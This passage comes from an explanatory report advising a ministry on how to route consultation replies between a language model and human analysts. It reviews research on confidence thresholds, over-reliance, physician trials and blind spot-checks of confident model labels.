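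In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a cleaner test by setting the threshold with one group of people and trying it on another. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The researchers asked GPT-4o "True or False" about each statement and recorded the probability it gave to the word "true". They then grouped statements with similar scores and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. This calibrated the scores, so about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 were true.

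In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing these probabilities. The researchers could then compare people with the model at every level:

send the case to a person if V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

Here x is the model's probability that the statement is true, V(x) is the share of such statements that people judge correctly, and max(x, 1 − x) is the model's own accuracy. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the model 50%. The rule sent statements between 0.33 and 0.69 to people and left the rest to the model. New participants then tested several arrangements:

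| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **People decide everything, without the model's probability** | 68.9% |
| **People decide everything and see the probability** | 72.3% |
| **Model decides everything** | 73.3% |
| **Routing, people do not see the probability** | 74.7% |
| **Routing, people see the probability** | 74.9% |

Routing beat the model alone by 1.6 points, the same gain as in Jain and colleagues' first wave. Showing people the probability on the routed statements added only 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. When people had to judge every statement, seeing the probability helped them considerably, but they would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false.

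The gain from routing will shrink as models improve at a given task. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The ministry can apply the same rule to its own labels. It needs replies with reference labels, and fresh labels for them from analysts who have not seen the model's. It can then compare the analysts' accuracy with the model's at each level of confidence and choose a threshold, which it should test on other replies.

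### Other remedies for over-reliance

The ministry could have analysts choose a label before they see the model's. Researchers call obstacles like this cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions they have reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations have, but that three of them failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

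*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the obstacles that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the model's, and many still abandoned a correct answer. Deciding first would at least give the ministry blind labels, which it needs to measure over-reliance and score the model.

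Jain and colleagues showed raters two contrasting arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. This prevented over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% of people without help. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides, and a model trained to do so might help more.

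Every rater who had help read a warning that the assistant was still learning and could mislead them, but those who saw verdicts with reasoning still over-relied on them. Because all the raters with help saw the warning, the study can't show whether it helped a little. Uncertain wording in the answer itself may work better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which phrases like "I'm not sure" made people rely less on a model's answers. But such phrases will also make people reject good answers unless the model uses them where it is likely to be wrong.

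Paying raters for accuracy also did little. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among raters without help, accuracy on sentences the model had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning still over-relied on them, and their overall accuracy did not improve. The bonus and every form of help also made raters slower.

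Practice was more promising. On the uncertain sentences, raters without help improved from 67.3% to 74.1% between waves, slightly more than the gain from evidence. Some of that improvement may come from weaker raters dropping out. It would still be sensible for the ministry to check how well analysts do after a few hundred replies before building them an elaborate assistant.

Teaching people about AI, as distinct from having them practise the task, may not stop them from following its bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether trained doctors would still follow bad advice when they were free to ignore the model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT. The researchers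 had inserted serious errors into the advice for half of the physicians, and that group scored significantly lower. The course did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

### Trials with doctors

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases where a general doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in varying order. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much each would help or harm the patient.

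Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out valuable actions that the model had suggested. The researchers calculate that plans including those suggestions would have beaten both the physicians and the AI as the physicians had used it. This calculation relies on hindsight, because it adds only suggestions that specialists had judged to be good, and a physician in the clinic would have to tell those apart from the bad ones.

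Physicians who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and longer conversations did not predict better plans. The form of the advice may be part of the problem, because it is easy to overlook one recommendation in a long answer. Having physicians accept or reject each action on a list might help, though it could also encourage them to accept everything.

Other trials with doctors fit the meta-analyses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without had 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with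 conventional resources, but the physicians with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. So the order of the opinions doesn't seem to be enough to make a physician and an AI together better than the stronger of the two alone.

These trials used written cases, so the model usually had the same information as the doctor. A person may add more when they know something the model does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists did better when given background information about the patient, but that AI predictions did not help them on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen in the image.

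An analyst at the ministry might know that a pipe burst in one town the week before the replies arrived, and so understand a complaint that makes little sense by itself. The ministry could send replies from that town to this analyst, regardless of the model's confidence.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Routing by confidence catches only the mistakes the model is unsure about. In Jain and colleagues' test, the model made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 were in the 1,638 sentences that no person saw. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

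Running the model 50 times does not reveal a mistake it makes every time. If the model always mislabels "Thanks for the wonderful new bill" as praise, all 50 runs will give the same label and the confidence will be 1. Comparing different models, as He and colleagues did to find gaps in their codebook, can expose some of these errors, but not those the models share.

Raising the threshold so that people see more of the confident cases can make the labels worse. The model was right on about 92% of its confident sentences. Jain and colleagues give two accuracy figures for people's majority vote on the whole set in the first wave, 80.6% and 84.7%, which imply that people were right on about 82% or 87% of the confident sentences. People would have corrected some of the model's 125 errors but introduced more of their own.

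Showing people the model's answer on confident cases risks making them rely on it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model was certain it was true than when it was undecided. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The drop shows that a final check may achieve little after a run of good advice, but it doesn't show how often a real system would mislead people, because the researchers invented the suggestions.

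A safer approach is to give people a random sample of the confident cases without the model's labels. Suppose the ministry's model is as accurate as the one in Jain and colleagues' test. It would keep 42,500 replies and mislabel about 3,200 of them. If analysts labelled a sample of 500, they would expect to find about 38 errors, and could estimate the error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points. They could also look for a pattern in the errors, such as sarcasm or a local word for a hosepipe ban, and write a rule that sends similar replies to a person.

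The ministry also needs this sample for its totals, because the correction for the model's errors works only if replies the model labelled with high confidence can also be selected.

Confidence also doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. A 5% risk of error may be acceptable for a complaint about dividends but not for a report of contaminated water. The ministry could send every reply that mentions illness or home dialysis to an analyst, however high the model's confidence in its label. It should also repeat the blind check when farmers start to write in or when it changes models, because a threshold that worked for one model on householders' replies may not pick out the right cases for analysts once the model or the respondents change.
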